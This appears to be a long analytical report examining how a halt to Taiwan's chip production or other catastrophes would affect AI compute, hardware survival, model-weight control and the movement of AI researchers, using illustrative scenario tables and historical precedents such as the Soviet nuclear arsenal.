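In 2022, American specialists in chip policy discussed what would happen if Taiwan's whole chip industry disappeared. One said the rest of the world would be at least a decade behind, because new fabs would have to run without Taiwan's engineers and their unpublished methods. According to an estimate published with the discussion, replacing the industry would cost trillions of dollars, and world output might stay at its early-2000s level for about 15 years. These were expert judgements, made before TSMC's Arizona site was producing any chips.

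More recent estimates are shorter. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in January 2026 that a new fab takes two to three years to build, as quoted in Stratechery's *TSMC Risk*. He expected the company's 2026 investment to add significantly to supply only in 2028 and 2029. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick (2025), in *Taiwan’s Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target*, think the United States is unlikely to gain meaningful independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030. Anthropic warned in its filing that a disruption could last for years because companies would have to build replacement fabs and then prove they worked, according to 聯合新聞網's *AI巨頭Anthropic上市文件點名台灣*.

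Wei's estimate of two to three years is the time TSMC needs to build one fab with support from its Taiwanese headquarters and suppliers. The 2022 estimate was for replacing thousands of specialists and hundreds of companies after losing them. TSMC's first Arizona fab suggests how long an intermediate case might take. The company announced it in 2020 and began making 4-nanometre chips there in early 2025, with help from experienced Taiwanese staff.

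Rebuilding AI chip production alone should be quicker than replacing the whole chip industry, because a government could give AI processors priority over chips for phones and cars. The Arizona site makes chips for Apple, AMD, Broadcom and Qualcomm as well as Nvidia, so some of its capacity could switch to AI processors. Samsung and Intel would take longer to help, since adapting a processor to another company's manufacturing process takes years. As a rough guess, modest production would return within two to four years if the Arizona site survived and the United States had working packaging plants, but reaching the pre-war level would take much longer.

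### What a halt does to the ranking

A halt in production would stop additions to the stock of AI chips without itself removing the chips already in use. If the stock multiplies by *g* in a year, the share less than a year old is 1 − 1/*g*. At the recent growth rate of 3.3-fold a year, that share is about 70%. If growth settled at 2.5-fold, the rate at which quarterly sales have been rising, it would be 60%.

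A halt to production would leave all those new chips in place. Suppose the world has 100 units of compute when Taiwan's factories stop, with 72 in the United States and 10 in China, in line with each country's share of the compute supplied since 2022. Another year of 3.3-fold growth in both countries would have taken them to 238 and 33. Without that growth, the United States would have 166 fewer units than expected and China 23 fewer, but the United States would still lead by 72 units to 10.

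Installed compute would keep rising for a few months as buyers set up chips they had already received. Individual AI developers could keep adding compute for longer by taking over processors that now serve advertising, video or smaller companies.

The ranking changes only if some countries keep making chips while others can't. In the table below, a tenth of the stock fails or goes out of use each year, so each year's stock is 90% of the previous year's plus new production. China starts by making two units a year, which is roughly in line with the estimate that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. All the growth rates are illustrative.

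| What happens after the halt | US and Chinese stock after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country makes AI chips | 65 and 9 | 52 and 7 | 43 and 6 |
| China makes 2 units every year, the US none | 65 and 11 | 52 and 13 | 43 and 14 |
| China makes 2 units, then doubles output every year; the US makes none | 65 and 11 | 52 and 21 | 43 and 63 |
| China does the same; the US makes 10 units a year from the third year | 65 and 11 | 62 and 21 | 70 and 63 |

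If China made two units a year, it would need about 14 years to catch up. If it doubled its output every year, it would overtake the United States in the fifth year, although annual doubling is a generous assumption for an industry that cannot buy the best foreign machines. If the United States made ten units a year, about a seventh of what the whole world added in the year before the halt, China would still overtake it in the sixth year, when Chinese output would reach 64 units. To stay ahead after that, the United States would have to expand its production too.

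Smaller countries could also move up quickly. A country that began with one unit and made three a year would have about 13 after five years. That is more than twice China's stock in the first row, which assumes China makes nothing.

China could make a large one-time gain by seizing finished chips, even if the captured fabs never restarted. At 3.3-fold annual growth, the last month before the halt would add about nine units to the world's stock. If Chinese forces found a month's worth of finished processors in Taiwan, they could almost double China's compute, though China would still have only about a quarter as much as the United States. The Taiwanese might ship those processors out or destroy them first.

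### Would China have a reason to attack?

Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that American export controls have given China less to lose from stopping Taiwan's chip production. When both countries could buy Taiwan's best chips, a war would have hurt both AI industries, but the controls now keep most of those chips from China. A Chinese leadership that thought the United States was about to gain an insurmountable lead might therefore want to stop production. It would also have a reason to hurry, because stopping production would do less damage to the United States as chipmaking in Arizona becomes more self-sufficient.

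Stratechery, a technology business newsletter, reaches a similar conclusion. It argues that if only the United States had AI that gave it an unassailable military advantage, China's best strategy would be to destroy TSMC, which it could do with missiles alone. It recommends letting China buy American chips and use TSMC, so that China would also suffer if TSMC were destroyed.

Mike Gallagher, a former Republican congressman, warned on 28 October 2026 that a large American lead in AI would give Xi Jinping a stronger reason to take Taiwan. Gallagher runs the defence business of Palantir, which sells AI systems to the Pentagon, and has long favoured a hard line on China. World Journal's *美前議員示警* also reports the response of the Chinese embassy in Washington, which called Taiwan an internal matter and said companies on both sides of the strait should cooperate.

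A war would be very costly for China too. Bloomberg Economics estimated in 2024 that it could cost the world economy $10 trillion, and China's electronics industry depends on Taiwanese chips. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick also list reasons China might hold back, including its weak economy, doubts about its armed forces and the possibility that its leaders think talk of AGI is overblown. They expect politics to matter more than AI in any decision about Taiwan.

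However, the Council on Foreign Relations reports that Chinese regulators are considering a rule that would stop companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance from having their advanced chips made at foreign fabs, including TSMC's. If regulators adopt the rule and Chinese fabs can replace the lost supply, losing TSMC would do less harm to Chinese AI.

Such an attack would also leave the United States with all its installed compute, as the stock-and-flow example shows, so stopping Taiwan's fabs would do little to prevent a breakthrough only months away. It would work better against an American lead expected to grow over several years, but only if China could keep increasing its own production during the war. A Chinese government that understood this would have less reason to attack late in the AI race than the warnings suggest.

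### Who gains in case A

At first, the United States would gain relative to its rivals. Its companies would have less compute than they had planned for, but rivals could not narrow the gap by buying more, and American developers would still have about seven times as much hardware as China. Hyperscalers would gain over developers who rent from them, since working processors would become scarce and valuable. Google would be especially well placed because it has both a large stock of processors and a leading AI developer.

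After about three years, the advantage would start to move towards countries that could still make and package AI processors. China would be the most likely to gain if its fabs kept running and expanding. It could make up for weaker chips by using more of them. Yadav and Reason estimate that training on older chips might cost up to 10 or 20 times as much, which a determined government could pay for some important models. South Korea could also gain, because it has leading-edge fabs and two of the three main makers of high-bandwidth memory. But it would need to stay out of the war and keep getting foreign machines and materials, and its fabs might struggle to replace the materials they buy from Taiwan.

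The date of the war would matter more than almost anything else. In 2027 the United States would probably have fabs but little of the packaging capacity it needed. By the early 2030s it might have both, and could then keep its lead in new production as well as in installed hardware. Attacks on Chinese fabs, or an effective ban on the foreign parts they use, would also favour the United States. If the fighting spread to South Korea and Japan, it would cut off most of the world's high-bandwidth memory and many chipmaking materials, and the United States would have trouble making complete processors even if its Arizona fabs were undamaged.

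China's later gains would also matter much less if the United States reached transformative AI with the compute it already had. Three to five years is a long time at the present pace of AI research, and American developers would have most of the world's processors during that period. But if progress depended on ever more new hardware, the halt in chip production would slow them down and give China's fabs time to catch up.

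## Surviving processors and copied models

With few or no new chips arriving, survivors would have to use the processors already installed and the models already trained. They could run an existing model, adapt it with a little more training, or train a new one from scratch. A single server can run a very capable model, but training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of processors working together.

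### What it takes to run, adapt or train a model

Memory is the main requirement for running a large model. MiMo-V2.5-Pro, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, has 1.02 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. Each takes up one byte, so the model is about one terabyte. vLLM is popular software for running models, and its setup guide, *MiMo-V2.5-Pro*, recommends one server with eight Nvidia H200 processors. Together these have about 1.13 terabytes of memory, which leaves about a tenth of a terabyte for the text the model is working on.

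Such a server, with eight processors, needs about nine kilowatts, which a small diesel generator could supply on about 60 litres of fuel a day. This figure is derived from Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's compute, which is based on 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and implies roughly 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

Larger models need more hardware, but users can run them on less if they accept compromises. Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot stores most of them in about four bits each, so the download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Willison (2026) in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard* reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more linked processors, which suits a company with many customers. QuantTrio's *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit* compresses the model to fit on one server with eight H200 processors, though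 compression this heavy usually loses some accuracy.

At the other extreme, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B has 27 billion parameters and would fit on a single H100 with room to spare. Willison reports that in August 2026 it scored within a point of GLM-5.2, which has 753 billion parameters, on an index that combines many tests. Small models tend to know fewer facts than large ones with similar scores, but a hospital or army unit with one working processor could still run a useful model.

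Adapting a model takes more memory than running it. Retraining every parameter takes roughly 16 bytes of memory per parameter, because the processors have to hold the corrections as well as the weights. A trillion-parameter model would therefore fill the memory of about 200 H100s. Another method needs only a few servers because it keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small set of extra numbers. Both methods take relatively little computation. Training MiMo-V2.5-Pro on another billion tokens (word fragments) would take about as many calculations as one H100 can do in a week.

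Training a new model takes far more computation. A common rule of thumb is that it requires 6 × *N* × *D* calculations, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. *Kimi K2* (2025), Moonshot's report on an earlier model, gives 32 billion parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, or about 3 × 10²⁴ calculations. The table compares this with three estimates from Epoch AI, two of which (GPT-5 and Grok 4) are speculative. The times assume that each H100 runs at 40% of its peak speed of about 10¹⁵ calculations per second.

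| Model | Calculations in training | Time on 1,000 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 3 months | 1 day |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | 5½ months | 2 days |
| GPT-5 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 years | 19 days |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 40 years | 5 months |

These times leave out the experiments and failed attempts that come before a successful run, which use a lot of compute. A country with a few thousand processors could in principle repeat the training of Kimi K2, but the result would be weaker than models it could already have downloaded. It would also need the training data. The 15.5 trillion tokens would fit on a handful of large drives (some 60 terabytes at about four bytes per token), but developers rarely publish their data in full.

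### Why training is more fragile

Servers running separate copies of a model can work independently, even in different cities, so if one fails, the others carry on. In a normal training run, thousands of processors exchange results at every step. They therefore need a very fast network, and a fault in one can stop the whole job.

Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues measured how often servers failed in two Meta clusters with 24,000 A100 processors between them (*Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, 2024). Over 11 months, the larger cluster had 6.5 failures for every thousand days of server use. If *n* servers work on one job and each fails at a daily rate *r*, the average time between failures is 1/(*n* × *r*) days. At the larger cluster's rate, a job using 2,048 servers, or 16,384 processors, would have a failure every 1.8 hours on average, and a job using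 131,072 processors would have one about every 14 minutes.

Developers cope with failures by saving their progress regularly and restarting from the last saved point on healthy machines. This works well only if someone quickly finds and removes the faulty ones. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model on 992 A100 processors, it had to restart more than 105 times, about once every 14 hours, according to *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026). *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites a finding that dealing with failures took up 56% of the training time. Survivors with inexperienced staff and worn machines might do no better, and they would need a large reserve of processors. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, 2025) estimates that large jobs would need 5 to 20% more processors than they use at any moment to cover failures.

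A damaged country would therefore lose the ability to train frontier models long before it lost the ability to run them.

### How quickly the hardware would wear out

If a fixed fraction of processors fails each year and nobody replaces them, the surviving stock is

S(t) = S₀(1 − f)ᵗ

where S₀ is the number working at the start, *f* is the fraction lost each year and *t* is the number of years.

The most quoted value of *f* is 9%. Gulf News' *AI's $400-billion problem* attributes it to Meta's study of its Llama model. It seems to be an extrapolation from the Llama 3 training run, in which Meta blamed faulty processors or their memory for about half of the unexpected interruptions. At that rate, such faults would affect about 9% of the processors in a year. Some of these probably needed only a restart, so fewer than 9% would have been permanent losses.

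Nobody has measured failure rates in a data centre after a war, when it might lack spare parts, steady power and proper cooling, but IBM's experience gives some idea of the possible losses. *ReviveMoE* reports that IBM had hardware failure rates of 2 to 5% a month, and that many of the failures needed repair by the manufacturer. Without any repairs, those rates would mean losing 22 to 46% of the hardware in a year.

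| Yearly loss | Basis | Left after 1 year | After 5 years | After 20 years | Time until half are gone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | An academic cluster, by one user's account | 96% | 82% | 44% | 17 years |
| 9% | Llama 3 interruptions | 91% | 62% | 15% | 7 years |
| 22% | IBM's lower rate, no repairs | 78% | 30% | 1% | 3 years |
| 46% | IBM's higher rate, no repairs | 54% | 5% | Almost none | 13 months |

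The lowest failure rate comes from an online commenter, quoted by the software engineer Goedecke in his look at how long AI processors last, who said that less than 20% of a university cluster had failed in six years. Goedecke also cites Google's claim that it has eight-year-old processors in constant use, and a February 2026 statement by the head of AWS that the company had never retired an A100 server. Both companies have an interest in making their hardware sound durable. Newer chips may be less robust. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* reports that memory errors occur about three times as often on an H100 as on an A100, although Cui found memory to be far more reliable than the rest of the processor.

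Some of the shorter estimates of AI chip lifetimes measure how long a chip stays economic to use. Gulf News reports that critics such as the investor Michael Burry expect AI chips to last two or three years, while Nvidia defends four to six. Part of the argument is that customers stop wanting an old chip once a better one is on sale. Epoch AI measures something similar with its "frontier lifespan", the time from a chip's release to the last very large model trained on it. If production stopped, owners would have no better chips to switch to and would keep using the old ones until they broke.

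How long surviving processors lasted would depend partly on how heavily operators used them. Shilov, in *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, reports an unnamed Google architect's claim that heavily used processors last only one to three years and that lighter use prolongs their lives. An anonymous claim is weak evidence, but it is consistent with Kokolis and colleagues' finding that technicians replaced processors about three times as often in one of two Meta clusters as in the other, possibly because its workloads were more demanding. An operator with enough electricity for only half its processors could make its stock last longer by keeping the rest as spares.

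### Stripping machines for parts

Repair crews could save many servers by taking parts from others. Suppose a data centre has 1,000 servers with eight processors each, and 9% of the processors fail at random during a year. The chance that all eight in a given server still work is 0.91⁸, or 47%, so without repairs, a model that needs all eight could run on only about 470 servers. Technicians could assemble 910 complete servers by moving the 7,280 working processors between machines.

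Real repairs would recover less than this because the parts have to match, and power supplies, network cards and pumps also fail. Newer systems that put several processors on one board and cool them with liquid would be harder to take apart. Survivors would also run out of machines to strip, so the failure rate would probably rise over time instead of staying constant, as it does in the formula.

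Differences in upkeep could change which country leads. Suppose the United States starts with 72 units of compute and China with 10, as in the earlier example, and neither makes new chips. If China lost 9% of its machines a year and the United States lost 22%, China would catch up in about 13 years. If the American rate were 46%, it would take less than four. Losses that high across a whole country would mean repairs had almost stopped, which is hard to imagine in case A but possible after attacks on the American grid and industry in case B.

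### Copies of the models

Model weights are easy to copy. A one-terabyte model fits on a portable drive, and a one-gigabit-per-second connection can transfer it in just over two hours.

The strongest open-weight models of late 2026 were all Chinese. In November, Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)* ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first with a score of 341, followed by Tencent's Hy4 with 327, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with 324 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3 with 323. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters, scored 321. These models would give China no exclusive advantage in a war, because anyone with a copy could use them. But other countries would lose their supply of new ones if China stopped publishing them.

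Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The gap is eight points, similar to that between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. That estimate dates from May. Later comparisons in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag at six to seven months in cyber capabilities and about seven in reasoning about pictures of furniture assembly. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests show. Some of that difference may arise because testers use the open models through outside companies that run them badly.

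Even with a lag of eight months, survivors without any closed weights would start with something close to the best AI in the world. Catching up could take much longer than eight months, however, because these lags reflect the pace of research in 2026, when developers had more compute every quarter.

Some of the know-how comes with the weights. The Decoder reports in *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* that Moonshot released Kimi K3 with a technical report and parts of its infrastructure, including tools for running AI agents at scale. Engineers elsewhere could learn a good deal from these, but they would still lack the judgement Moonshot's staff gained from failed experiments.

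### Decades without power

Stored copies of a model would eventually degrade. Solid-state drives store data as electric charge, which slowly leaks away without power, and consumer drives may start to lose data after a few years. Hard drives store data magnetically, which lasts longer, but their moving parts deteriorate, and after decades of disuse they may need specialist work before they can start safely.

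Readable weights would be useless without a machine to run them, and machines fail as capacitors dry out and solder joints crack. Those that still worked would also need matching drivers, operating systems and software libraries, and some programs will not start unless they can contact the company that licensed them. A collapse that killed 90 to 99% of people would probably kill most of the few specialists who understood these systems and leave the others struggling to stay alive. If power grids stayed down everywhere for decades, people would probably have to reinvent much of the computer industry before they could use an old model.

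Archivists have tried to prepare for catastrophes like these. The GitHub Arctic Code Vault holds copies of software on film intended to last 500 to 1,000 years. Researchers are also experimenting with storage in quartz glass and DNA. Most of these methods need sophisticated equipment to read the data, which a collapsed society is unlikely to have.

The danger is much smaller if even one region keeps its electricity. People there could copy the weights to a fresh drive every few years, keep a few suitable servers working and train new people to use them. New drives might be scarce, but one terabyte is tiny compared with the world's existing storage.

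A model is also more likely to survive if many copies exist. If each of 50 copies had only a one in ten chance of lasting 20 years, and their fates were independent, the chance of losing all of them would be about 0.5%. Their fates would not be independent in a worldwide blackout, which would threaten every copy at once, but the assumption would hold in a war that left Australia or South America with working grids. Closed models are at greater risk because their developers keep few copies and guard them closely.

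In cases A to D, some region would probably keep enough electricity to preserve the popular open-weight models. This is a judgement, and it is least certain for a pandemic so deadly that power companies everywhere lost their crews.

### What would be scarce after one, five and twenty years

After one year, most surviving processors would still work, unless upkeep had collapsed, and copies of good models would be plentiful. Large clusters with reliable power, a working network and people to run them would be scarce. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents needs about 110 megawatts, the output of a modest power station. In case B, if the United States had electricity for only a tenth of its 72 units, it could run about seven, fewer than China's 10.

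By the fifth year, damaged grids would have had time to recover, and the main shortage would be working processors. A country with skilled technicians might lose 9% of its processors a year and still have 62% of its original stock, while one without repairs could have 30% or much less. Better methods could make up for some of the losses. To offset a 9% annual loss, researchers would need to get only about 10% more out of each remaining processor every year. Moonshot claims on its Hugging Face page for *Kimi K3* that the model's new design made scaling about 2.5 times as efficient as that of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That is the company's own figure, from a time when it had plenty of experienced staff and could buy more compute. Researchers with a shrinking stock would probably improve their methods more slowly, but even a fraction of that gain would offset ordinary processor failures.

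After 20 years, the ability to make new chips would matter most. At a 9% yearly loss, only 11 of the original 72 American units would be left, while a country that started with none but made two a year would have about 19. The old weights would still be valuable to whoever had the chips to run them, but they would give no single country a lead because so many copies would exist.

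## Who controls hardware and weights when a state weakens

An AI company depends on many people's daily work to keep control of its processors and models. Guards keep strangers out of the buildings, courts uphold leases and sales contracts, and customs officers enforce export controls. Engineers manage the machines remotely, often from another country, and security staff watch for unusual access to the weights. A catastrophe could stop much of this work without damaging the processors. The table's estimates of how long each protection would last are rough guesses, because nobody has tested any of them for an AI company in a failing state.

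| Protection | What it needs | When it would probably fail |
|---|---|---|
| Remote management | Working links and sign-in systems | Within minutes of losing the links |
| Watching access to weights | Specialists at work who can see the systems | Within hours or days |
| Export controls | Customs officers, and help from foreign governments | Within weeks |
| Courts | Judges, and police to carry out their orders | Within weeks |
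| Guards and technicians | Wages, food and safety for their families | After one or more missed paydays |

If a government lost its communications, the first two protections would suffer most, and staff on site would probably take orders from a local manager. If it could still communicate but had no money, it would lose its police, customs officers and courts first. Data-centre guards usually work for companies, which might still have foreign customers and bank accounts, so in case D, the pandemic, a company's site could be better guarded than a ministry.

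A developer could also lose a model without anyone stealing it. Developers encrypt closed weights and give few people access, so the weights could become unusable if those people died or could not be reached.

### What happened to the Soviet arsenal

The best precedent is the Soviet Union, which broke up in December 1991 with about 35,000 nuclear weapons at thousands of sites. Dick Cheney, then the American defense secretary, pointed out that if the Soviets kept 99% of an arsenal of 25,000, 250 weapons would still be outside their control. Two decades later, nobody had found one outside Russia, according to *What Happened to the Soviet Superpower's Nuclear Arsenal?* (Allison, 2012). Graham Allison worked on the problem as a Pentagon official, so he had a stake in the American policy he describes.

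The Russian military first collected the tactical warheads, some of which would fit in a duffel bag. It brought back about 14,000 from other republics, most within about a year. Returning the 3,200 strategic warheads in Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus took until the end of 1996 because it had to be negotiated.

Ukraine's case is the most useful comparison for AI. The missiles were on its soil, and its president made the officers there swear allegiance to Ukraine, but Moscow kept the launch codes. Ukrainian engineers had developed many of the control systems and might eventually have taken them over. Konstantin Morozov, then Ukraine's defence minister, told Allison that the country lacked the technical means to maintain the weapons safely. Ukraine gave up the weapons in return for reactor fuel, aid and assurances about its borders.

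Russia had more trouble protecting the uranium and plutonium. In 1993 a navy officer stole four kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and a military investigator said potatoes were harder to steal. State funding for Russian science fell by 75% between 1991 and 1994. Allison still gives much of the credit for avoiding a disaster to nuclear workers who stayed at their posts. Theft therefore becomes more likely when a state can't pay its staff properly, but some of them will keep protecting dangerous things for a long time anyway.

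### What foreign money achieved

The United States paid for much of the clean-up through the Cooperative Threat Reduction programme, which began with $400 million a year from the defence budget. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) records 7,616 deactivated warheads, or 82% of the target, and all 194 planned closures of nuclear test tunnels and holes. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) quoted a less favourable assessment that less than half of the overall job in Russia was complete. It also covered the security of nuclear materials and new jobs for scientists, which are harder to achieve than dismantling missiles. According to the assessment, the delays were due more to politics than to technology or money.

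Several governments also set up the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC), which paid former weapons scientists to do civilian research. The National Academies' *International Science and Technology Center* counts about 74,000 participants and more than $860 million in project spending since 1994. That is roughly $12,000 per participant in total, which is little compared with the cost of almost any weapons programme.

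It is harder to tell whether the grants kept expertise out of dangerous hands. *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (Ball and Gerber, 2005) found that about a fifth of the Russian scientists surveyed would consider working in a "rogue" state. The Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?* reports that 12% of those with Western grants were willing to go to Iran, Iraq, Syria or North Korea, compared with 25% of those without. Deborah Ball concluded that the programmes worked. However, the scientists who won grants may already have differed from the others, and the State Department's ISTC programme funded the survey that was evaluating it. The atomic energy ministry also kept the survey team out of its institutes. *Swords into Market Shares* (Schweitzer, 2000) reports that few weapons scientists had sold their secrets by 2000, although tens of thousands had left their laboratories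 to become traders or handymen.

The US Department of Energy claimed that a similar programme had helped 16,770 scientists. The GAO, which audits federal spending for Congress, reviewed projects involving about 6,450 of them and found that more than half did not claim any weapons experience. The department later cancelled two projects at an institute it was worried about and began checking participants' backgrounds, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007).

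A foreign power trying to keep AI researchers from working for a rival would have difficulty deciding whom to pay, and it would need the host government's permission. Russia left the International Science and Technology Center (ISTC) in 2015, and the center moved its head office to Kazakhstan.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Officials could detect a missing warhead by counting their stockpile, but the theft of a model would be harder to notice because copying it leaves the original in place. If security staff had stopped monitoring, the owner might never learn that someone had taken a copy, and no later search could show that every copy had been recovered.

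Weapons knowledge is a closer parallel. The National Academies warned that one or two people like Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who gave American bomb secrets to the Soviet Union, could do serious damage. But stolen weights are easier to use than a stolen bomb design, because the model can run on a few servers, while a government with the design still needs plutonium or enriched uranium, factories and skilled staff.

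An army that seized a large cluster would usually do better to occupy the data centre than to move the hardware. An eight-processor H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, so the servers for 100,000 processors weigh some 1,600 tonnes. About a hundred lorries could carry them, but the army would then need a building with cooling, a fast network and a power station's worth of electricity, and it would have to reconnect the servers without damaging too many. Satellites could probably spot a site of that size.

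AI hardware is also easier to sell than a warhead, because thousands of ordinary companies want processors. A guard who stole a nuclear weapon would have had few potential buyers, most of them dangerous.

The Soviet Union also broke up without a war between its main republics. Russia wanted the weapons back and had a government able to collect them, and the United States, its former enemy, was rich and willing to help. In case B, the United States might have no working government to recover its AI assets and no friendly country with money to spare. China might offer to pay American engineers, but it would have little reason to help them rebuild an American industry. The Soviet record therefore probably gives too optimistic a picture of what would happen after a nuclear war.

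### Chips that already escape control

Smugglers evade export controls even when every government involved is functioning. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI, which published the comparison in September 2026, considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Trade records can also disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as different product codes. If the whole gap were AI servers, sold at the prices in the largest American smuggling case, it would represent about 180,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly 1% of all those sold worldwide by the end of 2025.

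In that case, prosecutors accuse Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, of sending $2.5 billion of the company's servers towards China through a sham company in South-East Asia. Fortune (2026) reports that he has pleaded not guilty. In another case, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at the sites it checked. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) includes the missing 50,000 in its list of alleged smuggling, though nobody has proved that they went to China.

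Most chip smuggling probably goes unnoticed. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists detect about a quarter of it, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. It considers anything from 10% to 80% plausible. Once the chips reach China, selling them there is legal. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 advertisements for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces.

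Washington depends on other governments to stop this trade. It asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips entering the country (Fortune, 2025). In June 2026, Malaysian customs officers seized 72 AI servers declared as ordinary computer parts, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026). The servers were worth less than 0.5% of the gap in the trade records. If the American government collapsed, Malaysia would have much less reason to keep checking shipments.

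Even so, smuggling alone probably wouldn't change which country leads. Epoch's central estimate is that smugglers moved about 3% of the world's compute to China through 2025. If they moved five times as much out of a weakened United States, the American lead in the earlier example would shrink from 72 units against 10 to 57 against 25. Much of the smuggled supply has also been new servers on their way to customers. If the fabs stopped, smugglers would have to take machines out of working data centres, which is slower and easier to notice.

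### Data centres in other countries

If the American government collapsed, American-owned data centres abroad could keep operating under local law, because the local subsidiaries would still have technicians, customers and bank accounts. They would be vulnerable, however, because they depend on headquarters for software updates, sign-in systems and encryption keys.

Some companies have begun to prepare for a break like this, though for political reasons. In 2025 Microsoft promised to keep backup copies of its code in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use them if necessary. Amazon has built a separate European cloud that it says can run without the rest of its network. Both are meant for ordinary cloud services, and neither has been tested in a catastrophe.

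A host government could use emergency powers to take over a foreign-owned data centre, or let a court appoint someone to run it. International law generally allows a state to take foreign property for a public purpose if it pays compensation. The owner could go to arbitration, but that takes years, and the owner might no longer have a government to support its claim. The host controls the roads, the police and usually the electricity, so it could shut down a data centre in minutes, but to run one it would need the help of people who know the system.

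After sanctions forced foreign leasing companies to recall their aircraft from Russia in 2022, the Russian government let its airlines re-register more than 400 of the planes and keep flying them. The owners had valid contracts but could not physically reach their planes. The airlines stripped some planes for parts and bought other parts through third countries. This let them keep an old fleet flying, but not replace it with new Western aircraft.

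The Dutch government had less success in 2025, when it used a 1952 law to take control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Guangdong plant, which packaged most of its chips, and managers there stopped following instructions from the Dutch head office. The government suspended its order within two months. A host government that seizes a site can still lose the foreign supplies the site needs.

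Malaysia would face awkward choices in cases B and C because both sides have data centres there. Alibaba opened its third in the country in July 2025, according to TrendForce (2025), and Microsoft has also built there. Fortune (2025) describes a Malaysian inquiry into reports that Chinese engineers had trained models in the country and planned to take them home. If they did so before a war, China would have the models even though Malaysia still had the servers.

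The same split exists inside the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their processors, so if courts stopped enforcing contracts, the cloud companies would have the machines while the developers had the weights and the researchers. The two groups would need each other, while Google would have its own machines, weights and researchers.

### Who could go beyond old models

Few new holders would have the hardware, power and staff for the largest training runs. These are judgements about the most likely holders:

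| New holder | What it would have | What it could probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Group with stolen closed weights | A strong model and a few servers | Run and adapt the model |
| Buyers of smuggled chips | Scattered processors, perhaps thousands | Run models and train small ones |
| Army occupying a data centre | Hardware and guards, but few specialists | Run existing models, if technicians cooperate |
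| Typical host country | One or more foreign-owned sites | Run models widely and train well behind the frontier |
| Host with a very large site and its own AI researchers, such as the United Arab Emirates | Power, hardware and some experienced staff | Possibly frontier work after recruiting more people |
| Cloud company that takes in a developer's team | Nearly everything except new chips | Frontier work |

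Stolen weights would give a thief only a short head start over people who had legally downloaded an open-weight model, and they would not include the know-how needed to build the next model. After the First World War, American chemical companies could use thousands of confiscated German patents but still struggled to make some of the dyes those patents covered, and DuPont recruited German chemists to help.

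A seized cluster would be worth more, but how long it kept that value would depend on whether chip factories were still running. If computing capacity elsewhere kept doubling every nine months, a holder that couldn't get new chips would lose about three-quarters of its share of the world's compute in 18 months. If chip production had stopped everywhere, the cluster could stay near the frontier for years.

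If the catastrophe happened soon, an army that seized both the weights and a working cluster would still need to find a research team to continue frontier work, but if it happened later, the model itself might supply enough of the missing expertise.

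## Where the researchers would go

Anyone who needed a research team after a catastrophe would have to recruit refugees, persuade researchers to stay, or take specialists by force. Governments did all three in the twentieth century. Those cases are a fairly good guide to what AI researchers might do, because economists have used decades of papers, patents and addresses to track earlier scientists.

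### What Germany lost

In April 1933 the new Nazi government ordered the removal of Jewish civil servants, including university staff. A decade later, Allied bombers wrecked many university buildings. *Bombs, brains, and science* (Waldinger, 2016) uses these events to compare the loss of people with the loss of facilities. Neither the dismissals nor the bombs singled out departments that were already in decline, so the departments that lost little show roughly how the others would have fared without their losses.

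Losing a tenth of its scientists lowered a department's output by 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much departments normally differ), while losing a tenth of its facilities lowered it by only 0.05. The bombed departments recovered, but those that had lost scientists did not. In related work, Waldinger found that colleagues who kept their jobs were no less productive afterwards; the lasting damage came from weaker replacements.

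The German result doesn't show that losing staff would hurt AI developers more than losing data centres. Any industrial country could rebuild a 1930s chemistry laboratory, but AI researchers need processors that only a handful of fabs make. If a war destroyed data centres and stopped those fabs, the loss of equipment could last as long as the loss of people. The result is a better guide to case D, where the machines survive and the staff do not.

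### What the receiving countries gained

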